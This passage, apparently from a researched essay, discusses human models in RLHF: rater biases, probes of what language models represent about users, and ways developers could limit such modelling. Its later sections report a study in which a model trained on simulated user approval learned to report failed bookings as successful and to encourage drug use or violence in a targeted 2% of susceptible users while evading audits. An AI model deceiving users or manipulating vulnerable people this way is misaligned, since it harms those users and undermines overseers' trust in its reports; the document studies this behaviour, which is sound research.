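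A model that fits people's answers better doesn't always lead to better inferred rewards. The group that learned to add up rewards gave answers that fit the summed-reward model more closely than the control group's did, yet the algorithm learned worse rewards from those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox attribute this to identifiability. Comparisons based on summed rewards can leave important parts of the reward function undetermined, such as a constant added to every step.

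Training people to calculate regret didn't carry over to a new game, and people in that group reported more trouble focusing. In that experiment, untrained people already fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the summed-reward model. So it may be easier to use the model people already follow than to train them to follow another.

These results are promising but preliminary. Most groups had nine or ten people, every test used a grid game, and the judgements about learned rewards come from reading graphs, not from statistical tests. The experimenters also told people what to value. When people use their own values, a new question might change which values they apply, and nobody could check the result against a known reward function. For single answers to the same prompt, summed reward and regret make the same predictions, so these methods matter mainly for longer tasks.

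### Time, narrow tasks and separate components

Another way to keep the model simple is to give raters more time. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure, and the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' original RLHF experiments typically answered in three to five seconds.

Slower comparisons can be worth collecting even though raters make fewer of them. In the earlier example, answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, but a biased rater adds 1 point to B. Suppose this rater takes five seconds per comparison, while another rater takes five minutes and makes only random errors. In 55 minutes, the biased rater makes 660 comparisons, and the majority almost certainly favours B. The slower rater makes only 11, but the majority has an 80% chance of favouring A.

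This assumes that reflection removes the bias completely. Reflection won't help with facts the rater can't see, such as a hidden error message, and it may not stop raters from answering strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach an AI system the norms they thought it should learn.

Narrow tasks reduce how much a system has to infer. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad. Schwarzer and colleagues' robots did much better with little data when the algorithm inferred where an object should go instead of inferring a whole reward function. For some tasks, a program can provide the feedback, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Developers can also train a narrow system to stop when it encounters a situation too different from its training data.

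But many valuable tasks aren't narrow. Planning a bus route may need only travel times and costs, but planning a city requires trade-offs between quiet streets, cheap housing and short commutes. Splitting the job into narrow tasks doesn't remove those trade-offs, because someone still has to make them.

A developer who needs a detailed human model could keep it in a separate component. Arbital describes a system that detects when a problem is about to require modelling a mind and passes it to a set of permitted models. For this to work, the system must recognise every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people partly influence. Arbital also considers having humans approve each new subject before the system models it, but notes that this would be very difficult if a request arrived every second.

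RLHF already has some of this separation. The reward model is usually a different network from the language model, and Horter and colleagues' judge is needed only during training. But the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, so knowledge about raters can pass from the reward model to the language model. A planner that searches for designs that score well under the human model creates the audit problem Kumar and Garrabrant describe, even if the planner contains no information about human psychology. Separation therefore makes knowledge about people easier to inspect, but that knowledge can still cause harm.

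### What language models represent about their users

A language model has already learned about people from its training text. A restriction would concern whether it also builds a model of the particular person using it.

Researchers often look for such a picture with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on hundreds of users' introductions. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes on some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama models generally beat simple baselines at predicting demographic groups. The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) reports that probes could also read representations of beliefs in two 7-billion-parameter language models.

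*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the neurons behind such inferences. In one example, a user mentioned enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style information box. The researchers call this dataset relatively contrived because it forces the model to state a guess it might not otherwise make.

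A successful probe doesn't prove that a model has worked anything out about the user, because the user's words may already give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

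A probe that scores 0.6 when the ceiling is 0.7 recovers 83% of the range between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.1, but only 17% if the floor is 0.58. Garg applied a floor based on the input text to four influential probing studies, including one about users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model represents its user.

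If preference inference needs a lot of detail about minds, that wouldn't support restricting how much detail an AI system models either. If a simple classifier can infer someone's age or gender from their wording, a capable AI system can probably do the same whenever it is useful, even if it has no existing model of the user.

Better evidence comes from changing the representation and observing what happens. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) learned a compact representation of a language model's inferences about its user, which researchers can read and overwrite. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. Different language models also represented their users in similar ways, which suggests these representations arise without anyone designing them.

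The refusal result also shows a drawback of removing them. A model that can't infer someone's intentions may be worse at distinguishing a worried parent who asks about poisons from a poisoner.

None of this means that language models represent what users want. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined how a model represents written profiles of people who review products. The profiles formed clear groups, but these reflected wording rather than taste. Across 1,500 users, a probe identified the favourite genre 44.9% of the time, while always guessing romance would have been right 53% of the time. This is only one test, but it shows that a detailed representation of a user can be nearly useless for inferring their preferences.

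### Manipulation learned from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a language model on its users' approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been trained to be safe, using KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision, or answers to political questions.

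Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to report failed bookings as successful, because the user couldn't see the error. In the emotional-support conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence.

These users all rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the emotional-support users independent-minded and a small minority easily influenced. Even when only 2% were easily influenced, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say who was easily influenced.

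Targeting makes the behaviour hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The trained model also scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all.

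The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. But nobody gave the model a theory of human weakness or asked it to manipulate anyone. The training treated approval as a direct sign of a good answer, which is about as simple as a model of humans gets, so keeping biases out of that model would not have prevented the manipulation.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one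 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis, and the risks were higher when users were more vulnerable.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave the riskier response a higher score. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

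The study adds to the simulations by giving evidence that approval from real users can reward the wrong behaviour. It isn't evidence that Claude manipulated people or targeted vulnerable ones. Users often asked for the validation or the ready-made message, and Sharma and colleagues note that the higher ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI.

### What developers can still restrict

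Supporters of richer human models can point out that both studies involve a mistake such models are meant to correct. A Boltzmann model treats a thumbs-up from someone in crisis as evidence of what they want. A richer model might give it less weight, just as Horter and colleagues lower β for choices that look biased. But it would have to detect that the person is in crisis, and a manipulator needs the same information.

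The 2% result helps the case for restrictions because it supports Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. A few rounds of training were enough to turn ordinary skill with language into targeted harm. But the result also suggests that a ban on psychological knowledge comes too late for systems built on language models. Such a ban is more plausible for a system that never learns from human text, such as one trained only on physics or mathematics.

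Writing a discounting equation into the human model adds almost no dangerous knowledge to a language model, because its training data already describes impatience many times. Developers have more control over what the model learns about each user and what they reward it for than over this general knowledge. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't target one person's weaknesses. Training on users' own ratings removes that protection, as does letting annotators rate their own conversations with the model.
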